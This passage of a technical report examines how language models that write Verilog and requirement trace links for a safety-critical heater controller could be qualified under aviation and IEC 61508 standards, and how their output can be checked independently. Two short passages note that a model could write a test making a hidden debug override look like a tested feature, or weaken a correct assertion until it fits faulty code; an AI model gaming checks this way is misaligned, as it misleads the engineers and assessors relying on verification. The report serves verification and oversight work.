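| TIC3 | 3 | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-3 |
| TIC3 | 4 | TUS-1 | TUS-3 | TUS-4 |

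Suppose the heater has a SIL 3 safety function and a model writes the Verilog, which makes the model TIC3. The team needs TUS-1 if its engineers check the Verilog itself well enough to detect the model's errors. It needs TUS-2 if they rely on testing the finished FPGA, which is derived from the Verilog, and TUS-3 if they do neither.

At TUS-1, the scheme highly recommends only a usage plan with a classification, and user documentation. TUS-2 adds assessment and configuration management of the tool in its usage context, problem management, and evidence from the tool's history. From TUS-3, the scheme highly recommends the tool's specification and evidence that its developer verified the tool against it. TUS-4 adds the tool's architecture, module design and module tests with coverage. A vendor could produce these documents for the software that runs a language model, but the relevant behaviour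 comes from billions of learned weights, which have no module design to review.

Checking therefore clearly helps a team under edition 3, because it keeps the team at the levels where a language model has some chance of qualifying. At SIL 3, the team still has some paperwork to do even if the check is good.

A model that writes trace links would most naturally be classed as TIC2. Showing that it makes no more mistakes than engineers do would not justify TIC1, because the class concerns the impact of the tool's errors compared with human errors, and a model that is right more often than an engineer could still hide a dangerous orphan.

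Annex H has no separate route for AI. The scope clause of the IEC draft limits its AI requirements to references to outside guidance. A language model that an engineer uses off-line therefore falls under the same annex as a compiler.

The table brings together the most defensible classification of each use. The aviation rows apply only when nobody fully checks the output.

| Scheme | Model writes the code | Model writes the links | Open to argument |
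|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Criterion 1 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 2 for links if they replace other work |
| DO-254 | Design tool | Verification tool | Whether the exclusion for completion of testing covers links to tests |
| IEC 61508, edition 2 | T3 | T2 | T1 for links, by analogy with requirements tools |
| IEC 61508, edition 3 draft | TIC3 | TIC2 | TIC1 for links, if their errors have negligible impact |

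### What a language model can supply

Someone who qualifies a tool starts with its operational requirements, which define what it has to do in this project. They test a fixed version against these requirements and document its known failures and limits. Aldec's qualification package for its DO-254 test system, as Fischler and colleagues describe it, contains a plan, the operational requirements, a test plan and an accomplishment summary. Under DO-330, the tool's developer and its user share the work.

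A team can write operational requirements for a language model, but they are hard to make precise. One for the heater might be: "Given a requirement and a block of Verilog, the tool shall report a link if the block helps to implement the requirement, and no link otherwise." Whether a reported link is correct depends on the meaning of "helps to implement", which engineers interpret differently. For a model that writes code, the equivalent requirement would be that the Verilog correctly implements the English requirement, which only restates the design task.

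Narrower uses are easier to specify. For example, a team could require the model only to convert a state table in a fixed format into Verilog, and another program could compare the result with the table. But the team may then not need a language model, because an ordinary code generator could do the conversion and would be much easier to qualify.

Testing is the part of qualification that suits language models best. A team can run a model on thousands of cases overnight, record every answer and measure its error rate. Keeping the model's version fixed is also straightforward if the team has the weights. With a hosted model, the team depends on the provider to keep that version available, perhaps for the 20 years the device stays in service.

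Known failure modes are harder to document for a language model than for a compiler. A compiler vendor can publish what triggers a bug and how to avoid it. A team can list a model's typical mistakes, such as confusing synchronous and asynchronous resets, but cannot specify the exact conditions under which the model will make them. Instructing the model to "take care with resets" may reduce these errors but does not rule them out.

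Rapita Systems notes that vendors generally don't qualify every feature of a verification tool. Similarly, a team could leave the model unqualified and qualify only a small program that checks its output. If that program checks only part of the output, such as whether each identifier exists, the rest needs a different check.

### Repeatability and correctness

A team can get the same Verilog from a language model nearly every time if it keeps the weights, prompt, software and hardware the same and has the model always choose the most likely next word. This largely addresses the common objection that language models are not deterministic, meaning that they can give different answers to the same question. Hosted services are less predictable, because the way they group users' requests can cause tiny numerical differences that occasionally change a word.

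Repeatability lets an assessor reproduce a result, the team rebuild an old baseline, and an engineer study an error they have found. But a repeatable model that misreads OT-1 and makes B2 count only samples above 120 °C will make the same mistake on every run. Agreement between ten runs therefore does not confirm that the result is correct.

The main difficulty in qualifying a language model is showing that its output will be correct on new input. A synthesis tool translates every `if` statement using the same programmed rules, so testing those rules provides evidence about designs that nobody has written yet. A language model has no equivalent list of rules that an engineer can inspect, and it may write different code if someone rewords a requirement without changing its meaning.

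Test results can still support a statistical claim if the test designs are a random sample of the work the model will do. The same rule applies as for a clean audit sample, so to claim fewer than one faulty design in 1,000, the team would need around 3,000 designs in a row without a fault. EL-Sayed uses the same arithmetic for software in operation, where a SIL 1 claim would need three million hours without failure for 95% confidence, or 4.6 million for 99%.

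Models are far from passing such a test on hard designs. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, even the best model failed more than one in ten of the harder tasks. A better model might pass, but the next project could differ from the sample, and the team would have to restart its count after each model update. The tests must also reveal every fault, and those in the public benchmarks miss some.

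### The precedent of synthesis tools

Hardware teams already depend on complex, unqualified tools. Fischler and colleagues found that most developers of airborne FPGAs don't qualify their synthesis and place-and-route tools. Instead, they assess the output through manual review and successful tests of the configured device.

Designated engineering representatives generally accept this. Fischler and colleagues suspect they do so partly because qualification is impractical. Vendors rarely release the development records, the aviation market is too small to give them a reason to, and most of the tools' service history comes from other industries. DO-254 discourages applicants from using a design tool that has neither independent assessment nor relevant history, because qualifying it may be too difficult.

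They also describe a version problem that users of language models will recognise. One vendor released new software about every six months. A team that can use only the version it qualified can't benefit from later fixes to known defects, which may make the product less safe. Fischler and colleagues proposed qualifying the stable "kernel" of a tool and assessing only what changes around it. This would be difficult with a language model, because further training can change behaviour throughout the model.

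The precedent supports leaving a code-writing model unqualified if the team verifies its output. In their report, Fischler and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a tool generates VHDL from an engineer's block diagram. They recommend treating the diagram as documentation and the VHDL as source code, which engineers then review. A team could treat a prompt and the resulting Verilog the same way.

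The model's output is easier to check than a synthesis tool's in one respect. An engineer can read six blocks of Verilog, but Fischler and colleagues consider a full manual review of a generated FPGA configuration infeasible in many cases.

But the precedent depends on two things that a language model lacks, and the first is synthesis tools' excellent record. The engineers whom Fischler and colleagues consulted had rarely or never seen a synthesis tool introduce an error in the previous decade, and none of the flaws in the study came from a malfunction in a properly used design tool. Weak checks might have been enough because there were so few errors to find. The same checks would miss more faults if a model made more mistakes.

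A synthesis tool also starts from a precise description. Verilog has a defined meaning, so engineers can simulate the code and the netlist with the same inputs and compare the results. A model starts from English, and engineers cannot simulate a phrase such as "after a trip". Fischler and colleagues attribute many errors in modern devices to the step in which an engineer turns low-level requirements into hardware code. A model that writes Verilog takes over that step, so its role is closer to the designer's than to the synthesis tool's.

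The standards require other people to review and test what designers produce, but don't require the designers themselves to be qualified. Treating the model like a designer is a more natural argument for leaving it unqualified, but it also calls for stricter checking. The team should review the model's code at least as thoroughly as a new engineer's, rather than apply the light checks it uses for a netlist.

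The report also warns that an unused input can still affect a device, and that testing every state of every such input quickly becomes impossible. The heater's `debug_en` pin is an example because T1 to T4 never set it high. If developers buy the design tool and the verification tool from one vendor, a single misconception can both cause an error and keep verification from catching it. The same could happen if one model wrote both the Verilog and the tests.

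### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Authorities have published much more about AI inside aircraft systems than about AI that helps engineers build them. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025), an interim policy with a cancellation date of 23 March 2026, covers the agency's own employees and contractors, so an applicant can't use it to justify a model-written design.

*BWB and AI* (JDA Solutions, 2026) discusses an aircraft that a company designed with AI, and finds no FAA rule or advisory circular specifically for assessing such a design. JDA Solutions expects the FAA to treat AI output as design data that must meet existing requirements, not as a substitute for engineering judgement. This is a consultant's interpretation, but it fits the FAA's existing approach to unqualified tools.

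EASA set out its general approach to AI in a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization. In it, EASA notes that engineers may struggle to describe the behaviour of learned systems fully through requirements, and that such systems may be sensitive to model updates. The paper covers AI in aviation generally, but both points apply to tool qualification, which depends on stated requirements and a fixed version.

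In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026) asked whether an AI tool could earn certification credit without human involvement, and answered that "we need a human in the loop" until someone updates the qualification standard. Charrier works for Wind River, which makes operating systems for embedded devices, and was speaking at a June workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

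One reason Charrier gave was that AI results are probabilistic and not deterministic. This is too strong a claim about a model with fixed weights and settings. Charrier's other questions would still apply to a perfectly repeatable model: how the developer trained it, whether anyone can estimate its false positives and false negatives, and whether anyone can explain how it reached a decision. ELISA called the workshop's debate over how far to trust AI tools "very live", so Charrier's view shouldn't be taken as the industry's agreed position.

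Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, classify uses of language models by the model's autonomy, the impact of its work, and how easily people can observe what it produces. They warn about both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection. By these criteria, model-written Verilog has a high impact, but people can read all of it. The most damaging errors in traceability links may be missing links, which nobody can observe, even though links seem harmless compared with Verilog.

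ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from the same workshop, points to draft ISO 22440 on AI and functional safety. This is the most relevant draft for a team that wants to qualify a model, because it has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ELISA also lists ED-324, an aviation standard planned for the end of 2026, but EUROCAE's title for it refers to "Aeronautical Products Implementing AI", which wouldn't describe a heater controller just because a model wrote its Verilog.

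### Products sold as certified tools

Some vendors advertise AI support and tool certification together. Computer & Automation's *AI Tool for Safety Engineering* describes Neuron Automation's Smart Engineer as a "T3-certified development environment" that combines safety engineering, DevOps and AI support up to SIL 3. A buyer could easily conclude that an assessor has approved the AI to write SIL 3 code.

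Computer & Automation doesn't specify which parts of the environment the T3 certificate covers, so its description doesn't establish that the AI assistant is certified. An environment can contain a certified compiler and an AI assistant that the certificate excludes, or includes only if an engineer approves every suggestion. T3 is a class of tool that includes ordinary compilers, not a grade of quality.

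Before relying on such a product, a team should read the certificate and the tool's safety manual, and ask the vendor:

- Which functions did the assessor examine, and is the language model one of them?
- Which version of the model does the certificate cover, and can the vendor change it remotely?
- Does the certificate cover writing code, writing links, or neither?
- What checks does the safety manual require the user to carry out on the AI's output?

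If the manual requires an engineer to review everything the model writes, the team still has to do that review, and the certificate adds little to the case for the model's output.

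## Checking model-generated links independently

A team that leaves its model unqualified needs another way to find the model's mistakes. Scripts can check identifiers, engineers and other models can judge whether a block implements a requirement, and tests and proofs can check what the circuit does. These checks can be tried on the heater controller, where a model has linked the debug override in block B6 to OT-2. OT-2 requires the heater to stay off after a trip until reset, and the override can break that requirement.

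### Scripts

A script can check the code in seconds for requirement identifiers that are missing, invalid or never cited. The tool Schlathölter describes looks for references in the implementation and the tests separately, so it can also find a requirement that has code but no test.

For hardware code, the script needs an accurate list of blocks. A text search isn't enough, because Verilog's `ifdef` directives can exclude a block from the circuit while leaving it in the file. The team can get the list from the tool that compiles the design, using the same settings as the real build. The team should then compare that list with the source file, because a block excluded from one build could be included in another.

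The script passes the false link, but running it on every revision saves engineers from spending review time on misspelled identifiers.

### Human review

Experiments with human analysts give reason to doubt that people will correct the errors in automatic tracing results, though research on automatic tracing often assumes they will. *TraceLLM* (2026), for example, aims to find as many true links as possible, on the grounds that analysts can discard the false ones during validation.

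Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues, in *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing*, gave 84 software engineering students a matrix to correct in about an hour. It covered a small Java program with 32 requirements and 17 system tests, which had 23 true links between them. The researchers chose the precision and recall of each starting matrix. They scored the results with F2, which resembles F1 but gives more weight to recall:

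F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The table shows the average change in percentage points, with "high" meaning above 50%:

| Starting matrix | Students | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | +38.1 | +33.8 | +35.5 |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | +21.0 | −11.1 | +6.3 |
| High precision, low recall | 14 | −14.5 | +23.8 | +11.1 |
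| High precision, high recall | 34 | −2.5 | −7.4 | −7.0 |

Students who started with a good matrix usually made it worse. Most final matrices had precision and recall between 50% and 70%, whatever the starting point. A reviewer who gets many decisions wrong will improve a bad matrix and damage a good one. No student recovered the true matrix, although each true link was found by at least one student.

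Recall fell by an average of 24 points among the fourteen students who reported checking all or nearly all of the proposed links, because they rejected many true ones. It rose by 5 points among students who reported less checking. Experience with tracing or software engineering made no significant difference. In follow-up work, many participants confirmed the same false links, so a second reviewer may not catch what the first one missed.

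These were students working on an unfamiliar program, and their course credit didn't depend on the quality of their work. They also linked requirements to tests, not to Verilog. The heater's designers would probably do better. But if their model is good, the matrix it proposes will already be fairly accurate, which is the least favourable case in the table. Cuddeback, Dekhtyar and colleagues concluded in *Towards Overcoming Human Analyst Fallibility in the Requirements Tracing Process* (2011) that such results radically change how to design a certifiable tracing process.

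A language model adds another difficulty, because it can supply a fluent explanation with every link. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that people follow incorrect automated advice and miss problems that the tool did not flag. Explanations can increase this over-reliance, although they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces it.

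A team can build this check into its review by giving the engineer B6 and the list of requirements, but not the model's link. The engineer then writes down which requirement explains each signal in the block. None of the five requirements explains `debug_en`, so the engineer has to stop at that signal. An engineer who first reads "B6 controls the heater output, which OT-2 requires to stay off" could easily agree and overlook `debug_en`.

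Checking links independently takes longer than approving a list. A team with a large design could reserve it for the blocks that control something dangerous, plus a random sample of the rest. The team could also plant some false links in the list and count how many its reviewers catch. It would then remove the planted links and use the catch rate to help judge the rest of the matrix.

### A second model

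A second model costs much less per link than an engineer, so a team can use it to check more links. In a large design, it could even compare every requirement with every block to look for missing links. These checks are more useful if the second model makes different mistakes from the first.

Engineers have studied this problem in programs written by people. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers from two universities each write a missile-defence program without communicating. On a million random tests, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

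*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

Many of the programs reflected the same misunderstanding. The specification asked whether three points could fit inside a circle of a given size. These programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

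*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) also tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. On ordinary tests, 66% of the pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than chance. This rose to 72% on edge cases, such as inputs exactly at a limit, like a sample at exactly 120 °C.

A three-way vote achieved only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or 27% when all three programs came from the same model. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference, so asking the same model again in different words is unlikely to provide much independence.

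Writing a program is a different task from judging a link. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied something closer, in which pairs of models judged whether fixed claims were true. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the chance that both accept a false claim is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

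Suppose each model accepts 10% of false links. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 1%. With the correlation of 0.25 that Gorbett and colleagues measured for the models' text answers, both would accept about 3.3%. The second model would catch about two-thirds of the false links that the first accepts, instead of nine-tenths.

Checking the links with a model from a different company may not help much. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the activity was read another way. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two came from different families. All 15 models had open weights, so the figures may not hold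 for the strongest current models.

The evidence is mixed on whether better models make more independent mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. A team can check how often its own two models make the same mistakes by testing both on links with known answers.

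A majority vote of several models can also be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. It may therefore be better to send a trace link to an engineer if any model objects, although this will produce more false alarms.

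The checking model should receive the requirement and the code, but not the first model's link or explanation. The team can also ask it about two opposite claims:

- After a trip, B6 always keeps the heater off until reset.
- After a trip, B6 can switch the heater on before reset.

If exactly one of two claims is true, a model that accepts both has made a mistake, and no answer key is needed to detect it. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their text answers. The method misses the error when a model consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

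A current model would probably notice `debug_en` in a design as small as the heater. None of these studies measured how often two models accept the same false link in hardware code, so a team would need to run its own test to estimate that rate.

### An assertion for each requirement

An assertion is a rule about a circuit's behaviour that a tool can check. Engineers usually write assertions for hardware in SystemVerilog. This one expresses OT-2:

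```systemverilog
// OT-2: after a trip, hold the heater off until reset
assert property (@(posedge clk)
  (trip_now && !reset) |=> (!heater_on until reset));
```

If the device trips while nobody is resetting it, the heater must be off from the next clock tick until reset. A simulator can check this only for the inputs a test supplies. A formal verification tool searches all the inputs the circuit could receive and either proves the assertion or returns a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that violates it. Some tools search only a fixed number of clock ticks, so a pass from them covers only sequences of that length.

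The formal tool exposes the debug override. In its counterexample, the sensor's fault line could go high, the trip could follow, and `debug_en` could then go high, which turns the heater back on. Simulating T2 with the same assertion finds nothing, because T2 keeps `debug_en` low. The formal tool would miss the override too if an engineer told it to assume that `debug_en` is always low, because the proof would then succeed. Reviewers should therefore read the assumptions as carefully as the assertions.

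Once the team removes the override, the assertion passes regardless of what the matrix contains. It checks that the device meets OT-2, not that B4 and B5 are the blocks responsible. A passing assertion is stronger evidence of implementation than a trace link, but it doesn't help anyone find the code.

Engineers still have to check that the assertion means the same as the requirement, because a compiler can confirm only that the syntax is valid. In the assertion above, `|=>` allows a delay of one tick before the heater goes off, but OT-2 doesn't mention a delay. As Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, a useful assertion needs valid syntax, the right meaning, and the right signals at the right clock ticks.

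It is easy to get an assertion's timing wrong. For example, *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (Müller, Liu and Drechsler, 2026) includes an adder that stores the sum of its inputs at each clock tick. The paper's assertion for this adder waits one tick, then compares the stored sum with the sum of the inputs at that later tick. If the inputs have changed, the assertion rejects a correct adder. The assertion should use the inputs from the previous tick.

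An assertion can also pass without checking anything. If a mistake in B3 kept `trip_now` low forever, the OT-2 assertion would pass because its condition would never arise. The team should use the formal tool to confirm that the condition can occur.

Models often write assertions that are true but catch few bugs. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AssertLLM2*, had six models write assertions from the specifications of 83 open-source designs. They proved the assertions on a correct version of each design, then tried them on 20 versions with one bug each. The table gives average results for a single run of the three strongest models:

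| Model | Assertions proven, per design | Design logic connected to the assertions | Design logic the proofs needed | Bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 of 38 | 65.7% | 23.3% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22 of 30 | 61.7% | 22.5% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 of 20 | 62.5% | 20.2% | 9.8% |

Combining the assertions from three runs raised the best result to 18.5%. Newer models would probably catch more, but the test left out bugs in clock and reset signals, and reset mistakes are common in model-written code.

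A model can also choose the wrong signals for an assertion. *PALM* (Afsharmazayejani and Tan, 2026) tested assertions for security properties on 22 designs. When small, older models did all the work, 58% of the assertions had valid syntax and 27% passed the formal check. When a conventional program chose the signals and a model wrote the assertion, the figures rose to 93% and 45%. Choosing signals is similar to choosing a block for a trace link, so a model that gets the link wrong may also write an assertion about the wrong part of the circuit.

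### Changing the linked block

An engineer can test a link by mutation testing, which means deliberately breaking the linked block of code and rerunning the requirement's test. If the test passes on the original code and fails on the altered code, the requirement depends on the part the engineer changed. If the test still passes on the altered code, either the test is too weak or the requirement doesn't need that part.

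The table shows one change for each link in the heater's matrix, plus the false link:

| Link | Change | Check | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 to OT-D1 | Remove one of the two registers | A1 | Fails |
| B2 to OT-1 | Treat exactly 120 °C as cool | T1 | Fails |
| B3 to OT-1 | Remove the test for three hot samples | T1 | Fails |
| B3 to OT-4 | Remove `fault_b` | T4 | Fails |
| B4 to OT-2 | Never set `tripped` | T2 | Fails |
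| B5 to OT-2 | Remove `~tripped` | T2 | Fails |
| B5 to OT-3 | Remove `~reset` | T3 | Fails |
| B6 to OT-2 (false) | Remove `debug_en` | T2 | **Passes** |

For B6, the pass means that T2 cannot detect any contribution from `debug_en` to OT-2. An engineer who investigates why will find the override.

The result depends on what the engineer changes. If the engineer forced B6's output permanently on, T2 would fail and the false link would seem correct. But T1, T3 and T4 would fail as well, because every signal to the heater passes through B6. The team should therefore change each signal or condition in a block separately.

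Mutation testing also reveals dependencies that the matrix leaves out. Breaking B4 makes T1 and T4 fail along with T2, so the team can add T1 and T4 to the list of tests to rerun when B4 changes.

The same method can test assertions. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, planted 20 faults per round in a design and checked whether model-written assertions caught them. They excluded changes that no longer produced a meaningful circuit:

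effective kill rate = faults caught / (faults planted − invalid changes)

If the rate was below 85%, the model received the missed faults and strengthened its assertions. Six of the seven designs reached at least 90%. The seventh, a memory controller, reached 36.8% after four rounds, because some changes to its timing had no visible effect within the clock ticks the tool explored. Other missed faults were in code that the build had switched off or in delay values that the tool ignores. A person therefore has to examine the missed faults before attributing them to weak assertions.

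These rates are much higher than those in *AssertLLM2*, but the model had an easier task because it saw the code and received feedback on what it had missed. The rates also measure whether the assertions detect changes to the existing code. If that code contains an error, the assertions may pass while the error is present and fail when it is fixed.

### Coverage from requirements-based tests

Coverage analysis starts from the code rather than the links. The team runs the tests it wrote from the requirements and lists the code and conditions those tests didn't exercise. Condition coverage exposes the override despite the false link to OT-2, because the coverage tool doesn't use the matrix.

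This works only if the tests come from the requirements. If the team asks a model to raise coverage, the model could write a test that sets `debug_en` high and expects the heater to come on. Coverage would reach 100%, and the override would look like a tested feature. Before adding a test to fill a gap, an engineer should find the requirement it would verify. If there isn't one, the uncovered code is an orphan.

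In software, an engineer can sometimes confirm a link by running one requirement's test and seeing which functions it calls. This is less useful for hardware because all the blocks run at once. Running T2 by itself exercises parts of every block in the heater, including blocks with no link to OT-2.

Coverage also can't tell whether the exercised code is right, only that a test reached it.

### When one model misreads a requirement

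Suppose the model reads "at or above 120 °C" in OT-1 as "above 120 °C". It writes B2 that way and links it to OT-1. Then it writes an assertion that the device trips after three samples above 120 °C, and a test that uses samples at 121 °C.

The scripts report no errors, the proof succeeds, the test passes, and coverage can be complete. The test also fails when an engineer breaks B2, which seems to confirm the link. Every check misses the mistake because it compares the code with the model's interpretation of OT-1 rather than with OT-1 itself.

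Writing assertions from the specification instead of the code removes part of this danger. *DeepAssert* (2025) warns that assertions generated from the code can inherit its errors and so miss them, and *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) gives a similar warning. In the *AssertLLM2* tests, giving a model the faulty code along with the specification helped it catch more bugs in some designs, but it caught far fewer in two larger ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the model following the faulty code.

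But two models can share a misreading even if neither sees the code. In the workflow by Müller and colleagues, one agent rewrites the requirements as structured scenarios. A second agent writes Verilog from the scenarios, and a third writes assertions from them. If the first agent mistakenly writes "above 120 °C", the other two will repeat the error. The third agent also receives feedback on assertions that fail, so it could weaken a correct assertion until it fits the code.

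The workflow's scenarios are a good place for a human check because they are in structured English, so an engineer can compare them with the requirements before the other agents start work. Clearer requirements would help too. Zrelli (2025), in *Enhancing DO-178C Compliance in Safety-Critical Software*, developed a restricted form of English for DO-178C requirements and a dataset for training models to translate requirements into formal logic. Zhang and colleagues check specifications against a set of rules for clarity and completeness before a model writes the code. Both approaches can reduce misreadings, but neither provides an independent reader.

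The most direct solution is for an engineer who didn't write the code to write each assertion from the requirement before seeing the Verilog. If there isn't time, the engineer can at least compare each model-written assertion with its requirement. Comparing assertions is more manageable than checking every possible link, since a design with 500 requirements might need only one or two thousand assertions.

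### Results for the debug override

The table shows how each check handles the false link from B6 to OT-2. It assumes that engineers wrote the assertion and T1 to T4 from the requirements, unless noted otherwise.

| Check | What happens | Exposes the override? |
|---|---|---|
| Script for missing, invalid and uncited identifiers | B6 has a tag and OT-2 exists | No |
| Engineer reviews the link with the model's explanation | The explanation sounds reasonable | Perhaps |
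| Engineer reviews B6 before seeing the link | No requirement explains `debug_en` | Very likely |
| Second model reviews the link | It may notice `debug_en` or make the same mistake | Perhaps |
| Simulate T2 with the OT-2 assertion | `debug_en` stays low, so the assertion holds | No |
| Prove the OT-2 assertion for all inputs | The tool sets `debug_en` high after a trip | **Yes** |
| Prove it while assuming `debug_en` is low | The proof succeeds | No |
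| Prove a model's assertion based on the code | The assertion may allow the override as an exception | Perhaps |
| Force B6's output on and run T2 | T2 fails, which seems to confirm the link | No |
| Remove `debug_en` from B6 and run T2 | T2 still passes | **Yes**, if someone investigates |
| Statement coverage | The tests reach every statement | No |
| Condition coverage | `debug_en` is never high | **Yes** |

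The proof works here because the override breaks a requirement. If B6 instead drove an unused pin with the temperature reading, no requirement would forbid it and every assertion could pass. Condition coverage might not reveal it either, because the tests would change the temperature anyway. To find it, the team would need the blind review or a mutation test showing that no test fails when the output is removed.

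For a small device, a team can run all these checks. For a larger one, it could run scripts and measure coverage on the whole design, write assertions for every safety requirement, and run mutation tests only on the blocks linked to those requirements. Engineers would then have more time to review what the tools flag.

### A record for each link

An auditor who opens the matrix two years later will want to know where each link came from and why someone accepted it. The team can keep a short record for each link. Here are two examples, the first from a later revision in which the team has removed the override:

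| Field | B4 to OT-2 | B6 to OT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | B4 in revision 15, OT-2 in version 1 | B6 in revision 14, OT-2 in version 1 |
| Author of the code | Language model, run 38 | Language model, run 31 |
| Proposer of the link | Language model, run 38 | Language model, run 31 |
| Model and prompt | Stored with run 38 | Stored with run 31 |
| Author of the assertion and test | Verification engineer, from the text of OT-2 | Verification engineer, from the text of OT-2 |
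| Check results | Assertion proven for all inputs; T2 fails if B4 never sets `tripped` | Assertion fails with `debug_en` high; T2 passes without `debug_en` |
| Decision | Accepted | Rejected, problem report opened |
| Signed by | Reviewer's name and date | Reviewer's name and date |

One run can produce hundreds of links, so the team should store the model's exact version, prompt, settings and input files in one record per run and refer to that record by number. The team can store the model's explanations there too, but not under "Check results", because an explanation from the model that proposed the link isn't an independent check.

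The author fields let an auditor see whether one model wrote the code, the link, the assertion and the test. If the same run produced all four, the record should name the engineer who compared the assertion and test with the requirement.

Rejected links are worth keeping because they show how often the model is wrong and whether its mistakes have a common cause. If several false links come from one run, the team can review the rest of that run first.

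When either end of a link changes, the build system can mark the link as suspect and rerun the proof and the mutation test overnight, but an engineer still has to decide whether the assertion matches the new wording of the requirement. The engineer's new signature should cover only the checks run on the current versions. The engineer shouldn't sign if the only result is that both identifiers exist, because that isn't evidence that the block meets the requirement.
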